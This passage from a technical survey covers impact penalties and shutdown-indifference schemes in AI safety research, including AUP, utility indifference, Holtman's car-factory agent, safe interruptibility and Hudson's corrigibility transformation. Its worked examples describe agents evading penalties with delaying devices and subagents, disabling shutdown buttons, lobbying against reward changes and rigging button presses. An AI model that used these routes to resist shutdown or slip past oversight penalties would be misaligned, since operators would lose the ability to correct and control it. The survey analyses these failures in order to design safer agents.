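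In an online discussion with Krakovna, Turner suggested that an agent asked to drive someone somewhere could build a self-driving car and start it with a single action. Krakovna objected that one penalty would then cover the whole journey, making it hard to tell which part caused the damage. The penalty would also be measured against never having set out, so the agent would be penalized for other people's reactions to the car.

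Krakovna added that the agent can't always know in advance where doing nothing will become dangerous. If it is driving and doing nothing would cause a crash, the absolute penalty for staying on the road grows with the harm the crash would do. If enough people are standing at the roadside, the penalty exceeds the reward for arriving, and the agent prefers to do nothing and crash. Turner thought this failure was easy to avoid, for example by keeping the agent in a lab where doing nothing is safe.

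Turner later attributed the problem to the choice of default action rather than the step-by-step comparison itself. Krakovna and colleagues had already suggested following the road as a default, but they noted that such a default is hard to define without referring to the task. Overman and Bayati's guarantee requires a default that is always safe, an assumption that excludes both the winding road and state H.

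### A device that makes waiting as good as acting

On the road, the agent benefits from a low value for doing nothing, but an agent trying to gain power under an absolute penalty benefits from a high one. If an action is the best one for an auxiliary reward, its advantage is 0, so the penalty equals the offset, V_i(s) − Q_i(s,∅). The agent can avoid this penalty by ensuring that a pause loses no auxiliary value.

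In 2018, soon after Turner first proposed AUP, a critic showed how an agent could choose the states in which its penalty is measured. Suppose the agent has found a way to seize control in 100 steps, and that control is so useful that an agent pursuing any auxiliary reward would seize it first. Each step towards control normally incurs a penalty, because doing nothing would postpone control by a step. The agent therefore begins by building a device that monitors it for the next 100 steps. If the agent takes an action at every one of those steps, the device delays it by one step.

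When three steps of the plan remain, the agent can act three times and then wait out the one-step delay, or it can do nothing once and then act three times, which avoids the delay. Both options take four steps. The two options also take equally long at every earlier step, so Q_i(s,a) equals Q_i(s,∅) and the penalty is zero. The agent therefore carries out the plan without a pause, waits one step at the end, and takes control.

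Turner replied first that the original version of AUP had an extra rule, called intent verification, which gave a large penalty to any action that serves the agent's own goal no better than doing nothing. Building a device whose only function is to slow the agent down would incur this penalty, and so would each step of the plan while the device is running. Turner noticed, however, that the agent could avoid the penalty on those later steps if the device worked only 99 per cent of the time. His second reply was that the original version also had a long-term penalty, which compared the results of acting and then staying idle for a long period, and that the device does not affect this comparison.

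The critic answered both points. Suppose making a paperclip takes five actions. An agent that cares only about paperclips might abandon the work after the first action and seize control instead, in which case the first action would serve its goal no better than doing nothing. The rule would then forbid that action, along with most other useful work. A second device could also undo the agent's effects whenever it detected that the agent had become idle, which would leave little for the long-term penalty to measure. Turner thought that building this device would use resources and break the rule as well.

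They did not settle the matter. Turner accepted that intent verification would block some harmless actions and saw this as a tuning problem. Another participant pointed out that a rule could prevent all harm by forbidding everything, so finding a setting that allows useful work might be the whole difficulty. The formula in *Conservative Agency* has no intent verification, so the only thing in it that counts against the device is the penalty for building it.

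### Building a second agent

AUP's penalty for doing nothing is always zero, because the two values it compares are identical for that action. An agent that gets something else to do its work can therefore do nothing forever without incurring a penalty. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) brings together the series of posts in which Stuart Armstrong developed this objection.

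The main example is a grid where the agent earns its reward when a robot reaches a blue button. The only auxiliary reward is for reaching a red button, so the auxiliary value depends on how quickly the agent could get there. The agent can build a second robot, or subagent, from parts next to it. It programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever serves the main goal. The agent's own route to the red button stays the same length throughout the building, so it incurs no penalty. Once the subagent is running, the agent does nothing and the subagent acts without restriction.

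An earlier post in the series, *Appendix*, shows what the subagent could do with that freedom. The agent is in a long corridor with alcoves at regular intervals. A robot that enters an alcove can teleport anywhere from then on, and the red button can be reached only by teleporting. With a strong penalty and no subagent, the agent zigzags down the corridor so that it is always exactly two moves from an alcove. If it can build a subagent, it stays where it is while the subagent enters an alcove and teleports to the blue button. The agent does better this way whenever walking would take at least three turns longer than building.

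Inaction rollouts limit the subagent but don't stop it. If the rollout policy is something other than doing nothing, the agent can program the subagent to protect the agent's access to the red button while the agent follows that policy, and to act freely as soon as the agent deviates. The agent always follows the policy in the simulations, so the penalty stays at zero, but in reality it does nothing, which frees the subagent. If the rollout policy is itself to do nothing, the subagent can't tell the simulation from reality and has to leave the agent's access to the red button unchanged in both.

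That restriction is weaker than the one AUP was meant to impose. Suppose the designer compares the current state with the one that would exist if the agent had never acted, and penalizes only increases in auxiliary value. With γ at 0.9, an agent that starts eight squares from the red button has an auxiliary value of 0.9⁸, or 0.43. If it came within three squares of the button on its way to the goal, the value would rise to 0.73 and the penalty would be 0.30. A subagent can take the same route without penalty, because the formula depends only on how quickly the agent itself could reach the button.

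The designer can't easily include the subagent's abilities in the formula, because the agent could get the same result with a machine that only travels in a straight line, or with a rolling boulder, and a boulder has no choices to evaluate. However, the agent does have to give up some control over the subagent. If the subagent would obey an order to press the red button, the agent could get the button pressed by shouting, which would raise the agent's auxiliary value.

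Penalties for lost abilities are harder to evade. Suppose the agent has to give its legs to the subagent. The agent can then no longer reach the red button, so it is penalized unless the subagent still takes its orders. Armstrong concluded that subagents undermine AUP, which limits an agent's power, much more than they undermine relative reachability, which makes the agent keep its options open.

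The agent can also evade the penalty without a second robot. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by restricting itself. For example, it can disable its own ability to turn while walking, which it never planned to use. It can then take the short route straight past the red button without ever being able to step onto it.

In a reply to the earlier post, Turner called solving this problem "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". A commenter on the later post traced the loophole to the term Q_i(s,∅), and warned that deleting it would give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary task. The commenter expected that a robust measure would have to include details of the environment, such as who is responsible for what. Turner disagreed, because simple measures had already worked in complex environments.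 But the environment in question, SafeLife, tests whether an agent damages patterns of cells, so success there is little evidence that a measure would work on an agent that can program another agent.

### Dividing by a scale that the agent can change

AUP divides the penalty by the sum of the auxiliary values after doing nothing, Σᵢ Q_i(s,∅). This sum varies from state to state, so the agent can reduce later penalties by first increasing it. In the earlier example, the sum was 20 and λ was 0.67, so a change of 4 in the auxiliary values reduced the reward by 0.134. In a state where the sum is 200, the same change reduces it by 0.013.

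Reaching such a state incurs a penalty that depends on how the agent gets there. Raising the sum from 20 to 200 in one step incurs a penalty of 0.67 × 180/20, or about 6. Raising it by 1 per cent at a time takes about 231 steps, each with a penalty of 0.0067, for a total of about 1.55 before discounting. The gradual route's total is about a quarter as large because the divisor grows along with the agent's power. If the sum would have risen without any action by the agent, the agent gets the larger divisor with no penalty.

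The divisor also depends on an arbitrary choice by the designer. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to each of three auxiliary rewards raises every auxiliary value by 10 when γ is 0.9, so the penalty before scaling doesn't change. But the divisor, which is the sum of those values, rises from 20 to 50, and the reduction in reward falls from 0.134 to 0.054. Turner and colleagues mention another possible divisor, the penalty for some mild action. Using it would remove the effect of the added constant, but the divisor could still vary with the state.

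### Using the agent's own reward as the auxiliary

In 2020 Turner proposed a version of AUP for very capable agents that changes several of these terms at once. Turner began with a loophole in the choice of auxiliary reward. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays switched on, which seems a reasonable measure of power. A clever agent could build a machine that checks whether the agent is pursuing this auxiliary reward and, if so, holds the agent's chances of staying on at their original level. V_i would then stay the same while the agent became much better at pursuing its real goal.

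Turner's answer was to use the task reward R as the auxiliary reward. An agent seeks power in order to earn more of R, and it can't become better able to earn R without raising V_R, the value on which the penalty is based. The new penalty is

λ · max(E[V_R(s')] − E[V_R(s'_∅)], 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s,∅)),

where s'_∅ is the state that follows doing nothing. The numerator leaves out the immediate reward, so the agent doesn't pay for simply doing its task. It counts only increases, because an agent that acts cautiously will often give up chances to earn more. The divisor is the amount the agent loses by pausing for one step, which is the offset from the decomposition, calculated for the task reward. If the divisor is zero, the agent does nothing.

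For the parcel robot, walking to the office leads to a state worth 10, while waiting leaves it in a state worth 9. Pausing reduces the value by 9 − 8.1 = 0.9, so the penalty for walking is λ × (10 − 9)/0.9, or about 1.1λ. Neither delivering the parcel, which ends the episode, nor using the front desk incurs a penalty. If λ is above 2.7, the robot leaves the parcel at the desk. The robot is penalized for getting into a better position, even when that is an ordinary part of the job.

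The divisor prevents the penalty from shrinking as the agent grows more powerful, but it also makes the penalty insensitive to how much the agent gains. If acting and pausing bring the same immediate reward, the divisor for the best action is γ times the numerator, so the penalty is always λ/γ. A step that raises the agent's future value by 100 receives the same penalty as one that raises it by 1.

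Turner tried the new formula on the off-switch grid, and the agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less. Under the earlier version without rollouts, it had done so at any λ up to 1. Evan Hubinger pointed out that leaving out the immediate reward is safe only if an agent that maximized R one step at a time would also be safe.

Armstrong's objection still applies to the new formula. Doing nothing still has no penalty, so an agent with a finished subagent can stay idle forever. The agent can also avoid the penalty for building the subagent by programming it to hold the agent back for one turn before it starts work if it is ready on time, and to start work at once if it is ready a turn late. Continuing to build and pausing for a turn then have the same value for R, as with the delaying device. Turner largely agreed that the underlying problem is the agent's ability to restrict its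 own future actions, but expected this objection to come from a fault in a particular design choice, as other supposedly fatal objections to AUP had.

All of these evasions assume an agent that plans ahead to maximize the penalized reward. Turner has since rejected that as a general picture of trained AI systems, arguing that rewards change how a system behaves during training without necessarily becoming its goal. A system that doesn't have reward as its goal might never look for loopholes in a penalty, but the prospect of losing reward might also not deter it from causing side effects in new situations.

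### Why a useful penalty cannot be neutral

A penalty that passes the trajectory-sum test would not solve this problem, because if the original reward makes a harmful policy optimal, the penalty leaves it optimal. Suppose walking through a vase has a return of 10 and walking round it has a return of 9. A potential-based term adds the same amount to both, so the agent still breaks the vase. The theorem from Jenner and colleagues extends this to every term that preserves the optimal policies for all possible task rewards.

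The penalty saves the vase only if it reduces the return of the careless route by at least 1 more than that of the careful one. This creates an intended incentive, and the agent can respond either by walking round the vase or by finding a way to break it without incurring the penalty. If evading the penalty completely reduces the agent's return by less than 1, evasion is better for the agent than walking round the vase. Raising the penalty for a broken vase from 5 to 50 then makes no difference, because the evading agent doesn't incur it. A stronger penalty helps only if the agent still incurs part of it when evading, and it also discourages useful work.

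Krakovna and colleagues' test for interference requires that no policy receives more from the added term than the default does. This is a weaker condition than neutrality. The signed difference fails the test because endlessly rescuing the vase receives 42.6, while leaving it alone receives 0. AUP's absolute penalty always passes because it never adds to the reward and is zero for an agent that does nothing. But the test only rules out gaining reward from the penalty, and an agent that arms the vase and lets it break also gets a penalty of zero.

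## Paying an agent to be indifferent to shutdown

In the off-switch test, the AUP agent left the switch alone because disabling it would have raised the agent's auxiliary values. Another approach, called utility indifference, gives the agent a reward at shutdown to replace the reward it is about to lose. If the two are exactly equal, the agent receives the same total reward whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button, so it gains nothing by preventing or causing a press.

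### How large the payment has to be

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 if it continues its task and 0 if its operators shut it down. It can disable the shutdown button, but doing so reduces its reward from 10 to 9. If the chance of a press is p, leaving the button alone gives an expected reward of 10(1 − p). This is less than 9 when p is above 10 per cent, so the agent then disables the button.

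The designer could add a fixed reward for being shut down. The table shows the agent's expected reward when the chance of a press is 20 per cent and causing a press also reduces its reward by 1.

| Payment on shutdown | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 10.4 | 9 | 11 |

With no payment the agent disables the button, and with a payment of 12 it gets itself shut down. With a payment of 10, the value of continuing, it leaves the button alone. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prove more generally that an agent that can make a press less likely by giving up some reward will do so if the payment is small enough, and an agent that can make a press more likely by giving up some reward will do so if the payment is large enough. They warn that if the payment is too large, an agent that can't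 reach its own button might deliberately do harm so that people press it.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends building agents whose goal is to be shut down. If such an agent worked out how to escape human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. The paper also argues that the risk of manipulation is not so serious. Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a large flat payment has a simpler drawback, because even a correctly programmed agent shuts down and does no useful work.

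Even a flat payment that is right at first can become wrong. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that wins the lottery. If its task is now worth 30, the payment is still 10, and disabling the button reduces its reward by 1, then disabling it is worthwhile once the chance of a press exceeds 5 per cent.

### Letting the agent calculate the payment

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a payment that adjusts itself. In the motivating scenario, a person with a detonator stands ready to destroy an AI that turns against humanity. Nobody understands the AI's goals well enough to say how much it would gain by doing so, and therefore nobody can set a matching payment by hand. Armstrong makes the explosion depend on a random event, such as a quantum measurement. In outcomes where the event occurs, the AI's utility changes from u to

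u − U(E₁) + U(E₀),

where U(E₁) and U(E₀) are its average utilities with and without the event, given the same history up to that point. The two averages are then equal, whatever u is.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, apply the idea to an agent that changes from an old reward R to a new reward R'. At the change, the agent receives a corrective reward of

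C = V\*(R,h) − V(R',h),

where h is the history so far. V\*(R,h) is the most the agent could expect under the old reward, and V(R',h) is what it will actually earn under the new one. When the agent goes on to earn V(R',h), the two V(R',h) terms cancel and its expected total is V\*(R,h).

Suppose the old task is worth 10 and the new task, which is to tidy up and stop, is worth 4.

| What the agent does before the change | V\*(R,h) | V(R',h) | Payment | Total |
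|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Prepares for the new task | 10 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Improves its prospects in the old task | 13 | 4 | 9 | 13 |

Before the change, the agent can raise its total reward only by doing better at the old task, so it behaves optimally for R. After the change, the payment is fixed, so the agent behaves optimally for R'.

The corrective reward and a potential-based shaping term are both differences between two values, but shaping compares two states using one potential, while the corrective reward compares two reward functions at one point in time. The corrective reward also fails the trajectory-sum test, since the agent's earlier actions determine its size. This is deliberate, because the corrective reward has to make the agent care about the old reward instead of the new one until the change comes.

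### Wristbands at a concert

Armstrong and O'Rourke's main example is a robot at a concert venue. At the door, it decides who gets a wristband marked "18 and over", and later it serves drinks at the bar. Half the visitors are old enough to drink, and judging by appearance gives the right answer two times in three. The robot can ask for ID, which lowers its reward by 1. There is a 1 per cent chance that a human checks the visitor afterwards, corrects any mistake and penalizes the robot by 1 for making it. At the bar, the robot gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

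If the robot bands only the visitors who look old enough, it is wrong a third of the time, and the human catches 1 per cent of those mistakes, so the average loss is 1/300 per visitor. Half the visitors end up with wristbands and buy a drink, so the total is 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300, or about 0.497 per visitor.

If the robot gives everyone a wristband, it is wrong half the time and loses 1 on one visitor in 200. It serves all the others, so the total is 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100. It therefore gives wristbands to teenagers to sell more drinks.

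To prevent this, the designer can treat work at the door as the old task and work at the bar as the new one, and add a corrective reward between them. A visitor with a wristband is worth 1 at the bar. If there was no penalty at the door, the correction is 0 − 1 = −1 for that visitor and 0 for a visitor without a wristband. The robot therefore gains nothing overall from an extra wristband. But it has already received the −1 correction by the time it is at the bar, so serving the drink is still its best choice.

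| Policy at the door | Total before correction | Total after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Band everyone | 0.990 | −0.0050 |
| Band those who look old enough | 0.497 | −0.0033 |
| Band no one | 0 | −0.0050 |
| Ask everyone for ID | −0.5 | −1 |

Banding those who look old enough is now the best policy, but only by about 0.0017 per visitor. The correction removes the motive to cheat and leaves only the weak incentive for accuracy that the human checks provide. A robot learning by trial and error might need thousands of visitors to detect that incentive.

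### Events the agent can rig

Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event riggable if the agent's policy can change its probability. For example, the agent can affect whether a visitor has a wristband, but not the visitor's age. They represent an event as a reward of 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The event is unriggable if this reward passes the trajectory-sum test, meaning that after any history, its expected value is the same under every policy.

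A designer can safely let an unriggable event decide which of two rewards the agent receives, because the agent can't change the odds. If the event is riggable, the designer can replace it with an unriggable one. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe two ways to do this.

The policy counterfactual is what would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. For the robot, the default could be to check everyone's ID. Its reward at the bar then depends on whether the visitor would have had a wristband under that policy, and giving one to a 16-year-old doesn't change that. The robot has to estimate the result of the default policy but doesn't have to follow it, which would lower its reward by 1 per visitor. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough.

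For an off-switch, the reward would depend on whether the operators would have pressed the button if the agent had followed the default policy. Actually pressing the button would then not affect the reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that this method is no use when people want real control over the agent.

The second method, the causal counterfactual, keeps the real event in control. The robot now earns 1 for serving a visitor whose ID a human has checked and found valid, loses 1 for serving a checked visitor without valid ID, and gets nothing for serving an unchecked visitor. It can't influence who is checked or how old they are, so handing out extra wristbands no longer raises its expected reward for serving drinks. The robot can still use wristbands to decide whom to serve, because a visitor with one may have been checked, and if so has valid ID, while a checked visitor without one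 does not.

### A car factory that lobbies

In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) tested a corrective payment on a simulated agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps. At each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. It earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After the sixth step, the public turns against petrol, and the reward for a petrol car changes to −2.

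The agent can delay this change to its reward function by building nine petrol cars instead of ten and spending its remaining resources on lobbying. Lobbying lowers its reward by 2, but each step of delay adds 10, because ten petrol cars earn 20 and ten electric cars earn 10. Without a corrective payment, the agent lobbied in every simulation where lobbying had any effect. When one act of lobbying could delay the change by two steps or more, the change never happened.

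Holtman's balancing term, which the agent receives when the reward changes, is

V_old(s) − V_new(s),

the optimal value of the current state under the old reward minus its optimal value under the new one. With this term, the agent did no lobbying at any of the eight levels of lobbying power tested, and it switched to electric cars as soon as the reward changed. Holtman claims only that the method suppresses the incentive to manipulate the process "partially, and sometimes fully", since the proofs depend on conditions that the real world may not meet.

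A fixed payment would have to be set very precisely to have the same effect. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) tried raising the reward for electric cars after the change instead of calculating a balancing term. At 1.5 per car, the agent lobbied to delay the change, and at 2.5 it lobbied to bring it forward. Among the values tested, the lobbying stopped only at 2 per car. The designer would need to know this value before starting the agent, because the agent could also lobby over a value chosen later.

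An indifferent agent also plans as if the change will never come. In one simulation, the agent stopped production to improve its petrol assembly line on the last step before the change, and then never used the improved line.

### No reason to look after the button

Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Utility indifference* lists three requirements for a switch between two goals. The AI should want to keep the switch working, should not want to prevent people from using it, and should not want to cause its use. The payment is meant to meet the last two requirements, but it gives the AI no reason to keep the switch working.

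Soares and colleagues prove that, up to the moment when the button is or isn't pressed, an indifferent agent acts exactly like one that is certain nobody will press it. It therefore won't give up any value to keep the button working. In their example, the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site and could make the machines stop safely in a shutdown. If leaving out this feature saves 0.01, the agent will leave it out, even if a shutdown with the machines still running has a value of −1,000.

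| Machinery | Value if nobody presses | Value of shutdown | Payment | Total if someone presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops safely | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Keeps running | 10.01 | −1,000 | 1,010.01 | 10.01 |

The payment rises to cover all the damage, so the agent leaves the feature out. For the same reason, it has no incentive to ensure that the subagents it builds obey a shutdown order.

Holtman's factory agent had the same fault. It could build a subagent to run a second petrol line, and it was indifferent between one that would obey a stop signal and one that cost the same but would not. Holtman corrected this by adding a penalty of 10,000 at any step where switching to the new reward would leave the agent unable to earn a minimum amount under it. The payment doesn't make up for this penalty, because the penalty also lowers the value of continuing. The agent then built the subagent that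 would stop. But the new reward counts only finished cars, so the agent still had no reason to make a subagent stoppable if that subagent built only petrol engines.

Holtman argues that part of the problem comes from the model Soares and colleagues used, in which nothing can alter the agent's reward function. In Holtman's model, the agent can rewrite its reward function, but it has a reason to keep the payment rule because a successor without it would behave differently. This reason is not very strong. When an outsider offered extra petrol cars in return for deleting the rule, the agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then began to lobby.

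### Pressing the button on bad news

In the version Soares and colleagues analyse, the payment is based on the average value of continuing in the cases where nobody presses the button. The agent can raise this average by controlling when the button is pressed. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it can expect 5. If it builds a device that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the average is 10. The agent then gets 10 from the toss on heads and a payment of 10 on tails.

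This works no matter how small the chance of a good result is. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a one-in-a-million chance of winning 1,000. If the agent buys one and arranges for the button to be pressed whenever it loses, it values the plan at 999. Fallenstein had already written about this kind of manipulation in 2014. Soares and colleagues add that an agent that can't reach its button could get people to press it by committing itself to destructive acts after any disappointing result. If people tended to press the button after results the agent considers very good, the agent would have an incentive to change that tendency.

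The coin trick doesn't work against Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward, which uses the value of the old task given what has actually happened. After tails, that value is 0, so the agent gains nothing from the arm. Soares and colleagues also suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem.

Armstrong's original proposal instead prevents the trick with a random event that the agent can't influence. But the agent then acts as if the event will not happen, so it will accept terrible bets. Suppose the explosives go off 999 times in 1,000, and the agent can take a bet that loses 10 if they go off and gains 1 if they don't. The formula compensates the agent for the loss whenever the explosives go off, so the agent treats the bet as a certain gain of 1, although on average it loses almost 10. Soares and colleagues make this objection.

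### A payment that comes too late

Carey studied agents that learn what people value from their instructions but may have an error in their programming. Operators can order a shutdown only when the agent is in a particular state, called the button state, and the agent always obeys. The reward for shutting down equals the reward the agent expects if it continues from that state.

Suppose continuing from the button state is worth 10, so the payment for shutdown is also 10. If avoiding the button state is worth only 9.9, the agent enters it and the operators can stop the agent. If avoiding it is worth 10.1, perhaps because the agent can use the button's parts for something else, the agent never enters. The payment makes the agent indifferent between shutdown and continuing once it is in the button state, but doesn't affect its earlier choice of whether to enter.

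In Carey's example, 10 per cent of agents have a reward function with a sign error, and in half of those cases the error leads to a loss of 50. If an agent loses a trivial amount of reward by avoiding the button state, the operators can shut down the faulty agents and expect an overall value of 0.9. If it gains a trivial amount instead, the faulty agents escape and reduce the expected value by 2.5. The operators can gain at most 2 in any case, so no strategy has a positive expected value.

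Holtman found the same sensitivity in the car factory. The agent pressed or disabled the button if doing so raised production by 1 per cent for a single step, and left it alone if doing so lowered production by 1 per cent. Holtman recommends making the button physically hard to tamper with.

The designer could instead set the payment equal to the most the agent could earn by avoiding shutdown altogether, which is 10.1 in the example. The agent would then be exactly indifferent, and the theory would not determine what it does. Carey considers having the agent follow human instructions whenever it is indifferent. But it would be indifferent whenever shutdown was an option, so it would need instructions every time, and there would be little point in making it autonomous.

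### A payment based on the wrong value

An error in the estimated value of continuing brings back the problems of a flat payment. Suppose the true value is 10 but the program that sets the payment estimates it at 15. Being shut down is then worth 5 more than continuing, so the agent gains by causing a press if doing so reduces its reward by less than 5. If the estimate is 6, being shut down is worth 4 less than continuing. If disabling the button reduces the agent's reward by 1, the agent disables it once the chance of a press exceeds 25 per cent.

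Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the calculation should use the agent's own model of the world, even if that model is wrong. An agent that also believes continuing is worth 15 has no reason to seek a press. But if it learns from experience that continuing is worth only 10, and the program doesn't update the payment at the same time, it again has an incentive to seek a press.

Potential-based shaping doesn't have this weakness, because errors in the potential function cancel out. The shutdown payment comes only once, and no later term cancels the excess.

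The agent can also manipulate the calculation of the balancing term, as Holtman discovered while trying to prove that the factory agent was safe. The term subtracts the value that the new reward would have for an agent with that reward alone. The factory agent could build a device that detects such an agent and slows its production of electric cars. The device never activates in reality, because the real agent has a different reward function, but it lowers the subtracted value and so increases the balancing term. In simulations, the agent built the device and then lobbied for its reward function to be changed earlier. Holtman's solution is to calculate the subtracted value as if the agent's physical reward function had stayed the same, so that the device would not detect the change.

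### Changing the learning rule

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong change how agents learn from experience instead of changing their rewards. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if it rains while the robot is outside, a person switches it off and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. The robot learns to prefer staying indoors, although its operators consider the outdoor work more important.

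"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour. When someone presses the button, a fixed policy chooses the agent's actions and might, for example, make it stop moving. A learning algorithm is safely interruptible if the agent still learns in the long run to act as if it would never be interrupted again.

Whether an algorithm has this property depends on how it values the next step. Suppose γ is 0.5 and an agent can either stay in a first state, earning 0.9 per step, or earn 1 for moving to a second state, where it can keep earning 1 per step. Without interruptions, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2. If, at least half the time, an interruption in the second state forces an action that earns 0, moving is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that accounts for interruptions stays in the first state.

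Interruptions don't change Q-learning's target, because it always uses the value of the best next action. For the move, the target stays at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the value of the next action the agent takes, even if that action is forced. The forced action is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, so after an interruption Sarsa's target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

Armstrong and O'Rourke correct Sarsa by adding an extra reward, equal to γ times the difference between the value of the action the agent would have chosen and the value of the forced one. Here that is 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, which brings the target back to 2. Q-learning needs no extra reward, because its update is the same with or without the interruption.

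The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. Constant interruptions could prevent this, so the program has to ignore some button presses at random, though fewer as training goes on. One schedule that meets the proof's conditions still ignores about 7 per cent of presses after a million steps, which would be hard to accept if the button were meant to prevent accidents.

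The method also requires the interruption to work by changing the agent's actions. If a person instead picks up the warehouse robot and carries it indoors, Q-learning will count the failed trip when it estimates the value of going outside. An agent that learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again also has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues found the same problem in the payment method.

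## Scoring each action by its predicted value with no regard for later reward

The reward for shutting down has to match the value of continuing, and an agent that plans ahead can gain from any mismatch. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) proposes a reward for an agent that doesn't plan for later reward. It aims to make the agent corrigible, meaning that the agent has no incentive to avoid a shutdown or a change of goal that its operators request through a designated channel. Hudson released the first version in October 2025 and revised it in August 2026.

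### Paying for predicted value

A myopic agent maximizes only its immediate reward, so it does badly at tasks that take several steps. In the hallway, a myopic parcel robot would choose the front desk, because walking to the office earns no immediate reward. The first step of the construction therefore replaces each action's reward with its predicted value, Q(s,a), under the original goal. The robot now receives 9 for walking, 8.1 for waiting and 6 for the desk, so it walks. In the office it receives 10 for delivering and 9 for waiting, so it delivers.

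An agent that maximized the discounted sum of these rewards would wait at the office forever instead of delivering. With γ at 0.9, walking and then delivering would earn 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18, while walking to the office and waiting there forever would earn 9 + 0.9 × 90 = 90. The new reward therefore fails the trajectory-sum test, and it is safe only because a myopic agent ignores the sum.

Myopia also makes state-dependent offsets harmless, including the one in a value-difference penalty. If the designer added 1,000 to every reward in the hallway, a planning robot would stay there to keep collecting it, but a myopic one would still walk.

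This protection doesn't extend to reward terms included in the prediction. If the original reward has a loophole, Q includes everything the agent could later gain from it. In the vase example, the signed difference was worth 42.6 to an agent that endangered and rescued the vase forever. If Q were computed from that reward, a myopic agent would receive 42.6 for endangering the vase and 0.9 × 42.6 = 38.4 for leaving it alone for one step, so it would endanger the vase. To prevent this, the designer would have to predict the value of the task without the signed difference and add that term separately to the current step's reward.

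### The direct route and the button

Scoring actions by their predicted value doesn't make an agent accept shutdown, because the predictions include the effect of shutdown. In Hudson's example, an agent has to cross a tile to reach a target, and crossing the tile may trigger a shutdown request. A button away from the direct route disables the tile.

Suppose the target is worth 32, γ is 0.95 and the tile sends a request 90 per cent of the time, as in Hudson's experiments. Suppose also that the direct route takes five moves and the detour past the button takes nine. Without interruptions, the direct route is worth 32 × 0.95⁴ = 26.1 and the detour 32 × 0.95⁸ = 21.2. If the agent has to obey every request, the direct route is worth a tenth of 26.1, or 2.6. An agent that plans ahead therefore presses the button, and so does a myopic agent that receives the predicted values.

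The second step of the construction lets the agent refuse requests without penalty. Taking the direct route and refusing is worth 26.1, so the agent no longer has a reason to make the detour, but it now refuses to shut down.

The third step scores every action as if the agent refused requests, whether or not it does. Accepting and refusing then earn the same reward. The last step breaks the tie with a bonus δ for accepting:

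- reward for taking action a and refusing = Q(s, a, refuse)
- reward for taking action a and accepting = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ

The table treats each route as a single action and uses Hudson's experimental bonus of 8.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Scored as if refusing | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 26.1 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Direct route, accept | 2.6 | 26.1 | 34.1 |
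| Button first, refuse | 21.2 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| Button first, accept | 21.2 | 21.2 | 29.2 |

The agent now takes the direct route and shuts down if asked. It receives the bonus for choosing to accept shutdown, even if no request arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one. Another reason the construction needs a myopic agent is that a planning agent could collect the bonus at every step, and 8 per step forever is worth 160, five times as much as the target.

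*Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, an online post about the method, points out that none of this involves deceiving the agent. The agent can know that accepting a request will probably prevent it from reaching the target, but its reward doesn't depend on that outcome.

Since the reward depends only on the current state and the chosen action, the training program can give it before the action takes effect. Tampering with the reward or the value predictions then can't change the reward the agent has already received, and later rewards don't matter to it. Holtman's factory agent, by contrast, could build a device that increased its balancing term. Hudson proves that the agent has no incentive to tamper even if training has mistakenly taught it to value the reward signal itself, provided that the mistaken goal is also myopic and the reward arrives at the same moment.

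### What the theorem guarantees

Under Hudson's formal definition, a corrigible goal is one whose optimal actions would never change if requested updates had no effect on the agent's goal in some set of states. The main theorem applies to every "basic" goal, meaning one whose rewards don't depend on what goal the agent has. This excludes an agent that values keeping its present goal for its own sake.

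The transformed goal is corrigible for every basic goal. A second part of the theorem assumes that an action has the same effects on the outside world whatever the agent's goal is. Under this assumption, the transformed agent can take the same actions as an optimal agent with the original goal, while always accepting requests, and it gets the same expected original reward up to the first request. The assumption fails if people treat the agent differently because of its goal. Hudson expects this different treatment to help the transformed agent, since people may cooperate more readily with an agent they can correct.

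The equality ends at the first shutdown request. In the example, an agent with the original goal refuses and earns 26.1, while the transformed agent shuts down, as its operators want, and earns 2.6 on average.

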